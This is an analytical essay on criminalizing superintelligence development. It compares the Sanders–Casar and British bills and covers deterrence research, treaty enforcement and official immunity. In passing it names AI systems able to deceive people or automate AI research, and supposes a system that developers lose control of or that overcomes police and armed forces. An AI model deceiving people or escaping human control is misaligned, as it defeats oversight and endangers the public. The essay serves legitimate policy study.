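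The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently and would also ban any system with one of several warning traits, such as the ability to deceive people or automate AI research. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would also pause work on other systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to resume that work. The European Union's AI Act only requires a notification at the same threshold.

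The maximum prison term is 20 years. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, apply the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses, and compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only partly right. American law contains at least two relevant crimes:

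- 18 U.S.C. 832 punishes anyone who willfully takes part in the nuclear weapons program of a foreign terrorist power, or knowingly supports it, with up to 20 years.
- 42 U.S.C. 2272 punishes anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority. The sentence is at least 25 years and can be life.

The first nuclear penalty matches the bill's exactly, but it applies to helping terrorists. The second covers conduct closer to a private company building something forbidden, and it is far heavier. The bill could therefore have set a heavier penalty and still cited nuclear law as precedent. The British bill sets its maximum at life imprisonment.

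For companies the positions are reversed, and Sanders and Casar propose a heavier penalty than 10% of turnover. They call it the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as forced dissolution, loss of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business. It would be hard to apply to a foreign developer, since an American court cannot dissolve a company registered in Paris or Shenzhen and could at most shut it out of the American market.

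The bill covers many people besides those who run the training. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, notes that the bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one warning trait, and that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. An investor could therefore be prosecuted for ignoring plain signs that the money was funding such a system. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, says that the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases", so lesser violations may carry lower penalties.

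Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention prosecutions for conduct abroad. American courts presume that a federal crime applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as it did in both nuclear statutes. The summary's measures for other countries are international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence. Neither source mentions requiring other governments to imprison anyone.

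Casar acknowledged the main practical objection, that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. A treaty duty to criminalize would partly answer this objection, because competitors in other state parties would face prison as well as American executives, but it would not cover competitors in countries that stayed out.

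Some AI company employees, whom the penalties could one day cover, have endorsed the bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity. Because the sponsors gathered these statements, they show that some staff support a ban but give little indication of how many. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal between the US and China, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

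The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the United States was winning the AI race. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Casar is already planning a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better successors. In an interview released on 11 November, he called this "skinny bill" a "really important priority" for the new Congress and said some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, so the shorter bill may include the same penalties.

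### Does human-rights law already require prosecutions?

According to a 2025 legal argument, human-rights law already obliges states to investigate and prosecute those responsible for lethal AI systems, so they do not need an AI treaty to acquire such a duty. The argument is based on the right to life, which is protected by Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Both treaties forbid governments to kill and require them to protect people from others, partly by making unlawful killing a crime. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in a 2018 general comment that states must investigate potentially unlawful deaths and, where appropriate, prosecute those responsible.

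The most useful precedent for AI is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish dump in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and gave them small suspended fines. The European Court held that this was not enough. It reasoned that a state may violate the right to life if it does not hold officials criminally responsible when they know that a dangerous activity may kill people and fail to use their powers to prevent it.

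This reasoning fits frontier AI fairly well if one accepts the warnings about it. Many of the people who build these systems have said publicly that the systems could kill large numbers of people, so a government could hardly plead ignorance after a disaster. The judgment also applies to officials, which matters because governments may order or protect the development of frontier AI. The Human Rights Committee's comment advises states not to develop autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use is compatible with the right to life.

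*Öneryıldız* is hard to apply to an AI treaty because the court was judging the response to 39 deaths, while a treaty would punish a training run before it had hurt anyone, and possibly one that never would. The European Court usually lets governments choose their own methods of prevention, and a strict licensing system might well satisfy it. The right to life therefore supports steps 1 and 2 of the ladder before a disaster and step 3 afterwards, when prosecutors could in many cases use ordinary manslaughter laws. It does not establish which training runs are dangerous enough to forbid.

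Human rights law also binds the United States and China, where the largest training runs take place, less tightly than it binds European states. The European Convention on Human Rights covers the members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, France and Germany, and individuals can take those states to court. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but declared its main articles non-self-executing. China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. Human rights law gives European governments some reason to accept an AI treaty with criminal penalties, but it cannot replace a clause that defines the crime and binds the United States and China.

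### The texts compared

| Text | Obligation | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty (2023) | States ban development above a compute cap (step 1) | States | None among its main provisions | Applies in each state party | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025), Article IX | States impose penalties that deter (step 2); a note raises crimes against humanity (step 6) | Researchers and organizations | Each state decides | No duty to prosecute nationals abroad | Proposal |
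| British bill (2026), May draft | National crime (step 3); the treaty it seeks need not include one | Individuals and companies | Life; the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover | Only if a substantial part of the work is in the UK | Introduced in September 2026; government opposed |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | National crime (step 3); government must pursue agreements | Individuals and companies, including funders | 20 years; dissolution | None mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Introduced in September 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
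| Right to life in human-rights treaties | Protect life; investigate deaths and prosecute where appropriate | Those responsible for deaths, including officials | National law decides | Mainly the state's own territory | In force, but China is not a party to either treaty and the US only to the Covenant |

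## Would the threat of prison deter researchers and executives?

The British and American bills both assume that people who would let their company risk a fine would not risk prison themselves. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind this in 1968. On Becker's account, someone considering a crime compares the expected gain with the expected loss, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost to the offender. The threat works when

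chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the crime.

A government can deter people by catching more offenders or by punishing them more heavily. In theory, doubling either has the same effect.

### Fines and prison terms compared

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion would face a maximum fine of £2 billion in a country that fines companies up to 10% of turnover for prohibited development, as the British bill would. If a banned model is worth £5 billion to the company, it still gains £3 billion even if conviction is certain. If the chance of conviction is one in four, the expected fine is only £500 million. The government would then need a fine of £20 billion, a whole year's turnover, to cancel out the expected gain.

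On top of the basic fine, ControlAI's draft British bill adds daily fines, here worth up to about £1 billion a year, and confiscation of the model. If a court acted quickly, these penalties would eliminate most of the £5 billion. But a trial of that size could take years, and the company might keep what it had earned in the meantime, or a copy of the model on a server abroad.

Suppose the executive who approves the training run would gain £10 million from it through shares and bonuses, and the chance of conviction is again one in four. Prison would deter the executive if the sentence cost them more than £40 million, or £4 million a year for a ten-year term. Two American antitrust scholars, Lande and Davis, put the cost of a year in prison at $2 million (roughly £1.5 million), according to a 2017 UK government review of research on competition law. At that rate, ten years would cost £15 million,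 and the executive would go ahead unless the chance of conviction were above two in three.

That figure probably understates how much the people who run AI companies value a year of freedom. An extra million means little to someone already rich, but a year in prison takes as much of their life as it would of anyone else's. An executive who valued a year of freedom at £10 million would be deterred by any chance of conviction above one in ten. The company can hire lawyers and pay its executives more in advance for taking the risk, but they would still have to serve the sentence themselves.

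The same review cites the American judge Richard Posner's argument that governments should generally fine companies, and should imprison individuals only when they could not pay the right fine. Prohibited development meets that condition, because hardly anyone could pay a fine in proportion to a £5 billion gain, let alone to the harm that supporters of a ban fear.

### Certainty and severity

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime such as theft and assault. The criminologist Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, also ranks likelihood first, speed of punishment second and severity last.

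Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment especially convincing:

- In a randomized trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes faced 25 years or more for a third. They had about 20% fewer arrests than similar offenders with one strike, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.
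- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offending barely changed at age 18, when defendants move to the adult courts and punishments rise sharply.
- In a national survey, young American men thought that their risk of jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points when they reached the age of adult responsibility. There was no convincing sign that they offended less.

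Nagin infers that most of a prison term's deterrent effect comes from its first months, and that adding years to an already long sentence deters little more. If that holds for AI, the difference between the American bill's maximum of 20 years and the British bill's maximum of life matters little. A two-year sentence that executives fully expected to serve might deter them better than either.

Unlike an 18-year-old car thief, the head of an AI company plans years ahead and has lawyers to work out the odds of punishment. Executives may therefore respond more to long sentences than the people in these studies did. They also have more to lose before any sentence begins. Nagin suggests that certainty matters so much partly because an arrest alone can make people lose their jobs, their standing and the respect of friends and family.

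Slow prosecution would particularly weaken deterrence in AI, because a large training run takes a few months, while a complicated corporate prosecution usually takes years. The verdict could come long after the company had released the model and trained its successor.

### Crimes committed for a company

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, covers offences that people commit on their company's behalf. It found 265 eligible studies on subjects such as price-fixing, pollution and workplace safety, and averaged the results for each kind of legal intervention. The table gives the averages for the largest group of comparable studies, those that measured a correlation at one point in time. A positive number means less offending.

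| Intervention | Offending by individuals | Offending by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.029 (11 results), not significant | 0.083 (10 results), not significant |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.095 (2 results), significant | −0.061 (18 results), not significant |
| Several kinds together | 0.096 (5 results), significant | 0.114 (6 results), significant |

Even the statistically significant effects are small. A correlation of 0.1 means that differences in enforcement account for about 1% of the differences in offending. Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 average effects across all study designs. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence and four were statistically significant, but none of those four was for punitive sanctions alone. Weaker research designs also tended to produce stronger effects.

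Supporters of prison terms can fairly reply that the review hardly tested their effect. Its punitive category includes prosecutions and fines as well as any jail terms, and Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and mild penalties. Light punishment that offenders are unlikely to face may well fail to deter them, but that would tell us little about whether a prison term would deter executives who thought it likely.

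*What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a shorter follow-up, used 80 results from 58 studies. Among single interventions, it found a significant deterrent effect only for regulatory policy. Its recommendations draw on "responsive regulation", in which an agency starts with advice and warnings and escalates to heavier penalties if a company does not cooperate. This supports adding prison terms to a system of inspections, as the British bill does, much more than it supports a treaty that requires a criminal law but leaves each state to decide whether anyone inspects the data centers.

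### Managers who faced jail for price-fixing

Price-fixing cartels are a better test of prison for executives, because the offence earns money for the company and the United States has regularly jailed managers for it. *How do antitrust regimes impact on cartel formation and managers' labor market?* (Fonseca, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports that American courts jailed 208 people in cartel cases between 2000 and 2009. They were 62% of the individuals found guilty, and their average term was 19 months.

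European countries have passed similar laws but jailed far fewer people. Britain made cartels a crime in 2002 and imprisoned three men in 2008 for rigging the market in marine hose, but later prosecutions collapsed because prosecutors had to prove dishonesty. Irish courts suspended every prison sentence they imposed for price-fixing between 2006 and 2017.

Harrington (2022) points out in *Developing More Vigorous Anti-Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence* that we see the cartels authorities convict but not the ones they deter, so we can't simply compare the number of cartels in these countries. Researchers have therefore mostly asked businesspeople and their lawyers what deters them.

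Survey respondents mostly rate personal penalties as the stronger deterrent. In a 2007 Deloitte survey described in the UK government review, competition lawyers and companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent and disqualification from serving as a director second. In a Dutch study in which respondents chose between detailed scenarios, a personal fine raised the probability of compliance by 13 percentage points, about twice the effect of a large fine on the company. London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011) reports that British businesses named reputational damage and criminal sanctions as their main reasons for complying, followed closely by fines.

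People may say in a survey that they fear prison and still fix prices. The Dutch result also concerns personal fines, so it supports holding individuals responsible but doesn't show that the penalty has to be prison.

Australian research casts more doubt on deterrence. A 2005 survey cited in the UK government review did not find that Australian businesspeople regarded prison as substantially more serious than the penalties they already faced. Beaton-Wells and Parker, in *Justifying criminal sanctions for cartel conduct*, call the empirical case for criminalization "thin". Part of the problem was ignorance of the law. Only 42% of the Australian businesspeople in one survey knew that agreeing prices with competitors was a crime, and under a quarter knew that it could lead to jail, according to The Conversation's *Will the ACCC's foray into film make its mark on cartel behaviour?* Parker (2013),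 in *The War on Cartels and the Social Meaning of Deterrence*, uses a survey of this kind and interviews with 25 cartel members to argue that deterrence policy wrongly assumes businesspeople know this.

Frontier AI developers would know the law, because there are few of them, all of them have legal departments, and they would follow the drafting of an AI treaty closely. Parker also questions whether businesspeople believe that the authorities will catch them. For AI developers, that would depend on inspections.

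Fonseca and colleagues avoided the problem of undetected cartels by studying cartels in a laboratory. They had 576 participants, in groups of four, act as managers of competing firms. The managers could agree to open a chat box and use it to fix prices, and a computer audited the markets at random. In one version, a manager in a detected cartel lost 35% of their performance pay, which represented a fine on company revenue. In another, the manager lost 35% of their whole salary, which represented a penalty on the individual.

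Managers formed fewer cartels under the personal penalty than with no law. But the difference between the personal and company penalties was not statistically significant, although the paper's summary suggests a clearer result. Participants earned about £13 on average and nobody faced prison, so the experiment is only a rough guide to a decision that might bring a ten-year sentence. The most useful finding for AI may be how participants acted when they played shareholders and chose the managers' contracts. In the two main versions, 60% picked the contract with more performance pay, and many said they wanted to encourage collusion. Shareholders who want a banned model might likewise raise the rewards for building it.

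The UK government review found much more research on whether having a competition authority deters cartels at all than on the effect of each additional penalty. The drafters of an AI treaty would be choosing between fines alone and fines plus prison, so the second kind of research is more relevant to them, but economists have produced little of it.

### The scientist who went to prison

The closest case of a scientist jailed for banned research is that of He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Chinese government guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged him with practicing medicine without a licence, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan,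 then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

China then amended its criminal law. Since March 2021, it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. He's case shows a scientist ignoring an official prohibition that carried no clear penalty, but we cannot know from it whether a specific criminal ban would have stopped him, because the amendment came after the experiment.

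Prison interrupted He Jiankui's career but did not end it. After his release in April 2022, he set up a laboratory in Beijing and announced plans for gene therapies. In 2024 he told the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* that he had resumed embryo-editing research, using discarded embryos and following Chinese and international rules. If that is accurate, he is doing legal work in the same field, which is a reasonable outcome for a criminal law. The general evidence on former prisoners is less encouraging. Nagin and two co-authors found that imprisonment either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

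The effect of He's sentence on other scientists is harder to judge. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a gene-edited child, which is consistent with deterrence. But most scientists in the field had condemned the experiment as reckless from the start, and few wanted to copy it.

Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company had been looking at countries that would allow the procedure, including the United Arab Emirates. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials that involve implanting edited embryos. Preventive says it will not go ahead unless research shows the technique to be safe. Still, by working in a country that allows the procedure, the founders of such a company can do something that China jails people for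 without breaking any country's law.

Embryo editing needs a small laboratory and a willing clinic, so it can easily move to another country. A frontier training run needs a very large data center, and few countries outside a treaty would have one. Research into better algorithms is more like embryo editing, because a handful of people can do it almost anywhere.

### Is AI easier to deter than other crimes?

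One argument for a criminal ban is that AI developers are unusually easy to deter. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty cites an estimate that fewer than 150 people can lead a frontier training run. A government could write to each of them by name and make them feel watched, which police cannot do with every potential burglar. Nearly all of them could also earn a very good living from legal AI work, so they would give up much less by obeying than the total value of a banned model suggests.

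A criminal ban would also give employees legal grounds to refuse to take part. In many American states an employer can dismiss staff for almost any reason, but courts have made an exception for people who refuse to break the law. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed Gordon Tameny to sue the oil company Atlantic Richfield, which he said had fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. The Texas Supreme Court recognized a narrower exception in *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck* (1985), for employees dismissed solely for refusing to do something that carries criminal penalties. A Texas engineer fired solely for refusing to work on a banned training run would therefore have a claim if the run were a crime, but might not if the ban carried only civil fines.

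The distinction between a crime and a regulatory violation also affects the professionals a company relies on. American rules of legal ethics forbid lawyers to help a client do something they know is criminal. Banks and auditors also treat a suspected crime as more serious than a regulatory dispute. A chief executive willing to pay a fine as a business expense might find that the finance department, the outside lawyers and many of the engineers were unwilling to work on the project.

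A large project needs many people, so even a small chance that each will refuse can make it likely that someone will. If 100 employees know that a run is illegal, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing and telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. The real figure would be lower, because a company could hire people who supported the project and tell the others as little as possible. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will have to agree. The British bill's ban on automated AI research would help prevent this, provided that the authorities could detect violations.

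The refusal argument requires only a clear prohibition, even if nobody goes to prison and employees never estimate their chances of being punished. An engineer who is unsure whether a run is illegal has a much weaker case for refusing, or for suing afterwards.

The main objection is that some AI developers are not motivated by money. Some believe that superintelligence will cure diseases and end poverty, and others that a less careful rival will build it if they do not. For such a person, the gain in Becker's formula is enormous, and no prison term can outweigh it. Under the British draft, intending to produce benefits "of any kind" is no defence, which makes these developers easier to convict but does not change their beliefs.

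Developers who expected to control a system that could overcome the police and the armed forces would also have little reason to fear a trial, so the threat of prison has to work before the system exists. Developers who expected to lose control of the system would have a stronger reason to stop than any criminal penalty.

Researchers and executives could also avoid prosecution by moving abroad, and how well a treaty can prevent this depends on how many states join and whether they extradite suspects. Deterrence also depends on whether inspectors can detect violations. A few researchers developing a more efficient training method on modest hardware would be much harder to detect than a very large training run, especially if AI systems were doing much of the researchers' work. If the expected punishment is the chance of being caught multiplied by the severity of the sentence, then when that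 chance is close to zero, a life sentence deters little more than a small fine.

### Executives and researchers

For executives, the evidence moderately favors the supporters of prison terms. Executives know the law, decide whether a run goes ahead, and have much to lose from an arrest. Without the threat of prison, a company that can afford the fine might have no financial reason to stop. With the Australian exception, the surveys suggest that businesspeople take personal penalties more seriously than corporate ones, and no good study contradicts this for executives who expect to be caught. But the same research gives no reason to think very long sentences would work better than a few years. To deter the heads of its AI companies, a state party would do better to fund inspectors and a specialist prosecution team than to raise its maximum sentence from ten years to life.

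For researchers, the evidence is weaker and depends on which researchers one means. An ordinary engineer on a frontier project gets a small share of the profit and can change jobs. The ban itself would probably be enough to deter most of these engineers, since it gives them a reason to refuse that their employer and the courts have to respect. Threatening them with long prison terms would add little and could discourage those who had already taken part from coming forward.

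The threat of prison is least likely to stop a committed specialist who wants to build superintelligence and has an offer from a country outside the treaty. The best argument for prosecuting this person is incapacitation, meaning that someone in prison cannot easily offend. Nagin considers long sentences an inefficient way to prevent ordinary crime, but a car thief is easier to replace than one of 150 people able to lead a frontier run. Prison kept He Jiankui out of the laboratory for about three years, which is a long time in AI. However, the state would have to catch the specialist first, and the specialist's colleagues could continue the work.

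## Would such laws make the treaty more credible if governments themselves might cheat?

A government that joins an AI treaty holds back its own companies and has to judge whether other governments are doing the same. Supporters of a duty to criminalize think a government's promise is easier to believe when its criminal courts can enforce it. Their argument is reasonable for private companies but much weaker when a government runs the banned program itself.

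### Why a national crime might reassure other governments

To pass the law, a government has to find time in parliament, overrule some of the country's most valuable companies and accept that its own citizens may go to prison. A government that meant to let its companies cheat would have little reason to do all that. Once the law exists, prosecutors and opposition politicians can appeal to it, and a later government that wanted to drop the ban would have to repeal it in public.

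Passing such a law is evidence of good faith only if it would burden a government that planned to cheat more than an honest one. A government that controls its prosecutors and judges can pass the strictest law at little risk to itself, so the same law is more credible from a country with independent prosecutors. Even there, it offers less assurance than it seems to. The United States stopped opening most foreign bribery cases in 2025 without changing the statute, and an American president can also pardon federal crimes. Opponents in Congress would probably argue, with some justification, that the duty would constrain the United States more than China.

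Making banned AI training a crime also allows police to investigate it. International inspectors can go only where a treaty lets them, usually accompanied by host government officials. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a short-notice "challenge" inspection can take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, and no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. National inspectors have more power than international ones but less than police. ControlAI's draft British bill would let them enter business premises but not private homes. If banned training is a serious crime, police can get a warrant to search an engineer's flat, seize the laptop, trace payments and arrest people. These powers would be especially useful against a small team that rents its chips and leaves little for inspectors to see.

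Matching criminal laws would also leave fugitives fewer places to go. Most countries extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both states, a rule called double criminality, and often only if the crime carries at least a year in prison. If Britain jailed people for a banned training run and Canada only fined them, a Canadian court would normally have to refuse a British extradition request. This benefit would come slowly, since a third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack complete laws to implement it.

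A duty to prosecute would also make it harder for a cheating government to blame a private company. In general, a state is not responsible under international law for what private people do, unless it directed or controlled them or adopted their conduct as its own. A government caught with a banned training run on its territory could therefore say that a rogue company was responsible. If the treaty obliged it to prosecute, the other parties could ask whom it had charged. A government that blamed a company and then opened no investigation would be in breach regardless of who had ordered the run, so the other parties would not need to prove who did. A duty only to prevent private runs would partly achieve this, but a government could much more easily maintain that it had tried to prevent a run than that it was prosecuting those responsible.

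### Borrowing from the International Criminal Court

Each of these benefits depends on national authorities wanting to act. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University's law college, looks for an international remedy. Pearce points out that most proposals for an AI treaty borrow their enforcement ideas from the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, which deal mainly with states. But companies and individual researchers do most AI development, so Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), the leading example of states jointly enforcing international rules against individuals.

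Pearce wants drafters to look at two features of the ICC. Under the principle of complementarity, the court takes a case only if the states that could try it are unwilling or genuinely unable to do so. The court's statute also sets out in detail how its members must cooperate with investigations. Such cooperation would matter for AI because the data center, the developers and the company responsible may all be in different countries.

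Pearce also identifies a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company trains a banned model in a country with weak rules and then profits from it in countries with strict ones. A regulator can't reasonably be expected to review what a company does outside its own country, so Pearce concludes that some international oversight is necessary. But a state can also close the loophole without an international court, and probably more effectively, by making it an offence to possess or sell a banned model no matter where the company trained it, as the American bill would. The European Union already fines companies for putting prohibited AI systems on its market.

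Pearce acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison with the ICC. The ICC tries individuals, while an AI treaty would mostly concern corporations, and many people would see genocide as far more heinous than training an oversized model. Pearce thinks it "improbable" that states would give an international criminal court power over dangerous AI development, and suggests only that a treaty should include some penalty for breaking it.

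Complementarity is the most useful of Pearce's suggestions if governments might cheat, because it lets another court take the case when the suspect's own government refuses to act. But the ICC has no police and depends on its members to make arrests. It issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024.

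### When the government is the violator

The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and, with the United States and Britain, was one of its three official custodians from 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the weapons program had existed.

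The convention already obliged the Soviet government to prohibit and prevent such work. A criminal statute would have added nothing while that government lasted, because the prosecutors answered to the leaders who had ordered the program. The police used their strong powers of search and seizure to hide the evidence.

A government could run a banned AI program in much the same way. It could put the chips on a military base, classify the project and hire people who would face prison for talking about it. The only person on the project at risk of prosecution would then be an engineer who reported the treaty violation.

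Governments can also exempt their own agencies when they write the law, though they don't always do so. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 229 makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use a chemical weapon. It exempts federal agencies only for holding, transferring or receiving weapons that await destruction. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, so the exemption now covers little.

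In American law, the offence of developing an atomic weapon applies only to people who act without authority, since the government makes such weapons lawfully. If Congress copied this wording for AI, staff at a federal laboratory could carry out a training run that the treaty forbade without committing a crime under American law. A treaty could prevent this by requiring each party to apply its offences to public officials and state laboratories.

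The British bill comes close to doing that. In Britain an Act of Parliament binds the Crown, which here means central government, only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown, so a prisoner could not have it enforced in a state-run jail. ControlAI's draft avoids this problem for the bans themselves, because sections 11 and 16 bind the Crown to the prohibition on superintelligence and the controls on the steps towards it.

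Part 4 of the draft has no such clause, although it contains the offence of concealing information, the inspectors' powers and the Home Secretary's emergency orders. A court might decide that some of Part 4 binds the government by implication, since a ban without penalties would be pointless. Otherwise a ministry would be subject to the ban but could lawfully turn the inspectors away. The Home Secretary also authorizes the inspections, so one minister would have to send inspectors into another minister's laboratory. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is clearer about who is liable. No court can convict the Crown itself under the act, but civil servants and soldiers are liable like anyone else.

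### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

The Harvard Sussex draft convention is the fullest answer so far to the problem of governments that will not prosecute. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Robinson of the University of Sussex directed the program that began work on it in 1996. Judges, diplomats, prosecutors and defence officials from several countries, including Russia and South Africa, helped develop the text at workshops over the next two years. Meselson also led the team that traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the military facility.

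Meselson and Robinson pointed out that individuals decide to make biological and chemical weapons, whether as officials, suppliers, scientists or terrorists, while the weapons treaties are directed mainly at states. National criminal laws, where they existed, differed in how they defined the crimes and protected the accused, and they generally did not cover visiting foreigners. Meselson and Robinson wanted the crimes to have the same standing as aircraft hijacking, which states have agreed to punish wherever it happens.

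Under the draft, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires, stockpiles, transfers or uses a biological or chemical weapon commits an offence, as does anyone who orders or helps others to do so. Each state party would have to make these acts crimes, with penalties that reflect their gravity. It would also have to give its courts jurisdiction over its nationals abroad and over any suspect on its territory whom it did not extradite. If it learned that a suspect might be in the country, it would have to investigate and, if the circumstances warranted, detain the person for prosecution or extradition.

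Article II of the draft, which deals with governments, would bar an accused person from pleading that they had acted in an official capacity, followed a superior's orders or complied with their own country's law. Barring the last plea would defeat the simplest form of cheating, in which a government makes its own program legal. Junior staff would have a defence if they reasonably believed the treaty did not prohibit their work, although a superior's order would not be enough to show this.

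These rules go well beyond ordinary treaty practice. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* lists seven treaties that served as models, on subjects such as hijacking, hostage-taking and the theft of nuclear material. Of these, only the Convention against Torture rules out a defence of official capacity or superior orders.

The draft and its commentary do not quite match on foreign suspects. Article V's duty concerning suspects found on a state's territory covers every offence, including development. But the *Commentary to the Draft Convention* describes jurisdiction based on presence alone as compulsory only when someone has used a weapon. An AI treaty would have to settle this clearly, because a banned training run is much closer to developing a weapon than to using one. On the narrower reading, the head of a foreign government's AI program could visit without risk unless the host country,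 or a state seeking extradition, had some other connection with the run.

The Netherlands presented the draft to a legal working group of the European Union's Council on 31 January 2002, and several delegations commented favorably. That April the British government included the idea among 11 measures in a consultation paper on biological weapons. In November the Foreign Office told a parliamentary committee that the government "would be ready to see" the proposal taken forward. Meselson and Robinson expected that a group of sponsoring states could take the text to the UN General Assembly and have an agreed version within about a year, but no group did. The commentary, last updated in about 2008, still listed only the Netherlands and Britain as having publicly taken note of the draft.

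Nobody formally rejected the draft, so the reasons for its failure are partly guesswork. One is probably that Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, dealt with governments' most urgent worry, terrorists, while leaving government scientists alone. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains over several paragraphs why a new treaty was still needed after the resolution, which suggests that its drafters were hearing the opposite. The timing was also poor, because in 2002 the United States had renounced its signature of the ICC's statute and passed a law to shield its personnel from the court.

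Governments have also tended to exempt themselves from such treaties. The 1998 convention on terrorist bombings does not apply to armed forces carrying out their official duties. The Harvard Sussex draft would have exposed governments' own officials to arrest abroad over weapons that nearly all governments had already renounced, yet it found few sponsors. A similar AI treaty would expose officials to arrest over a technology that the leading governments consider vital to their economies and armed forces.

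### Immunity for officials

Two weeks after the Dutch presentation, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, made the task harder. In 2000 a Belgian judge had issued an international arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the court ruled against Belgium by thirteen votes to three. It held that merely issuing the warrant violated Yerodia's immunity as a serving foreign minister, even though nobody had arrested him and the warrant made an exception for official visits. The court found no exception to that immunity for war crimes, and added that treaties obliging states to prosecute or extradite suspects leave such immunities intact.

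The International Court of Justice also listed the situations in which a foreign minister can still face trial. The minister's own country can prosecute or waive the immunity. Some international courts have jurisdiction even over people in office. Once the minister has left office, other countries can prosecute, though only for some acts. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* accepts most of this. It concedes that Article II would not apply to heads of state and certain senior officials while they are in office, but argues that it would apply afterwards.

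Very few people have this personal immunity, which France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2025), limited to serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. The scientist in charge of a secret government AI program would instead depend on functional immunity, which protects officials in foreign courts for acts they performed on behalf of their state, even after they leave the job.

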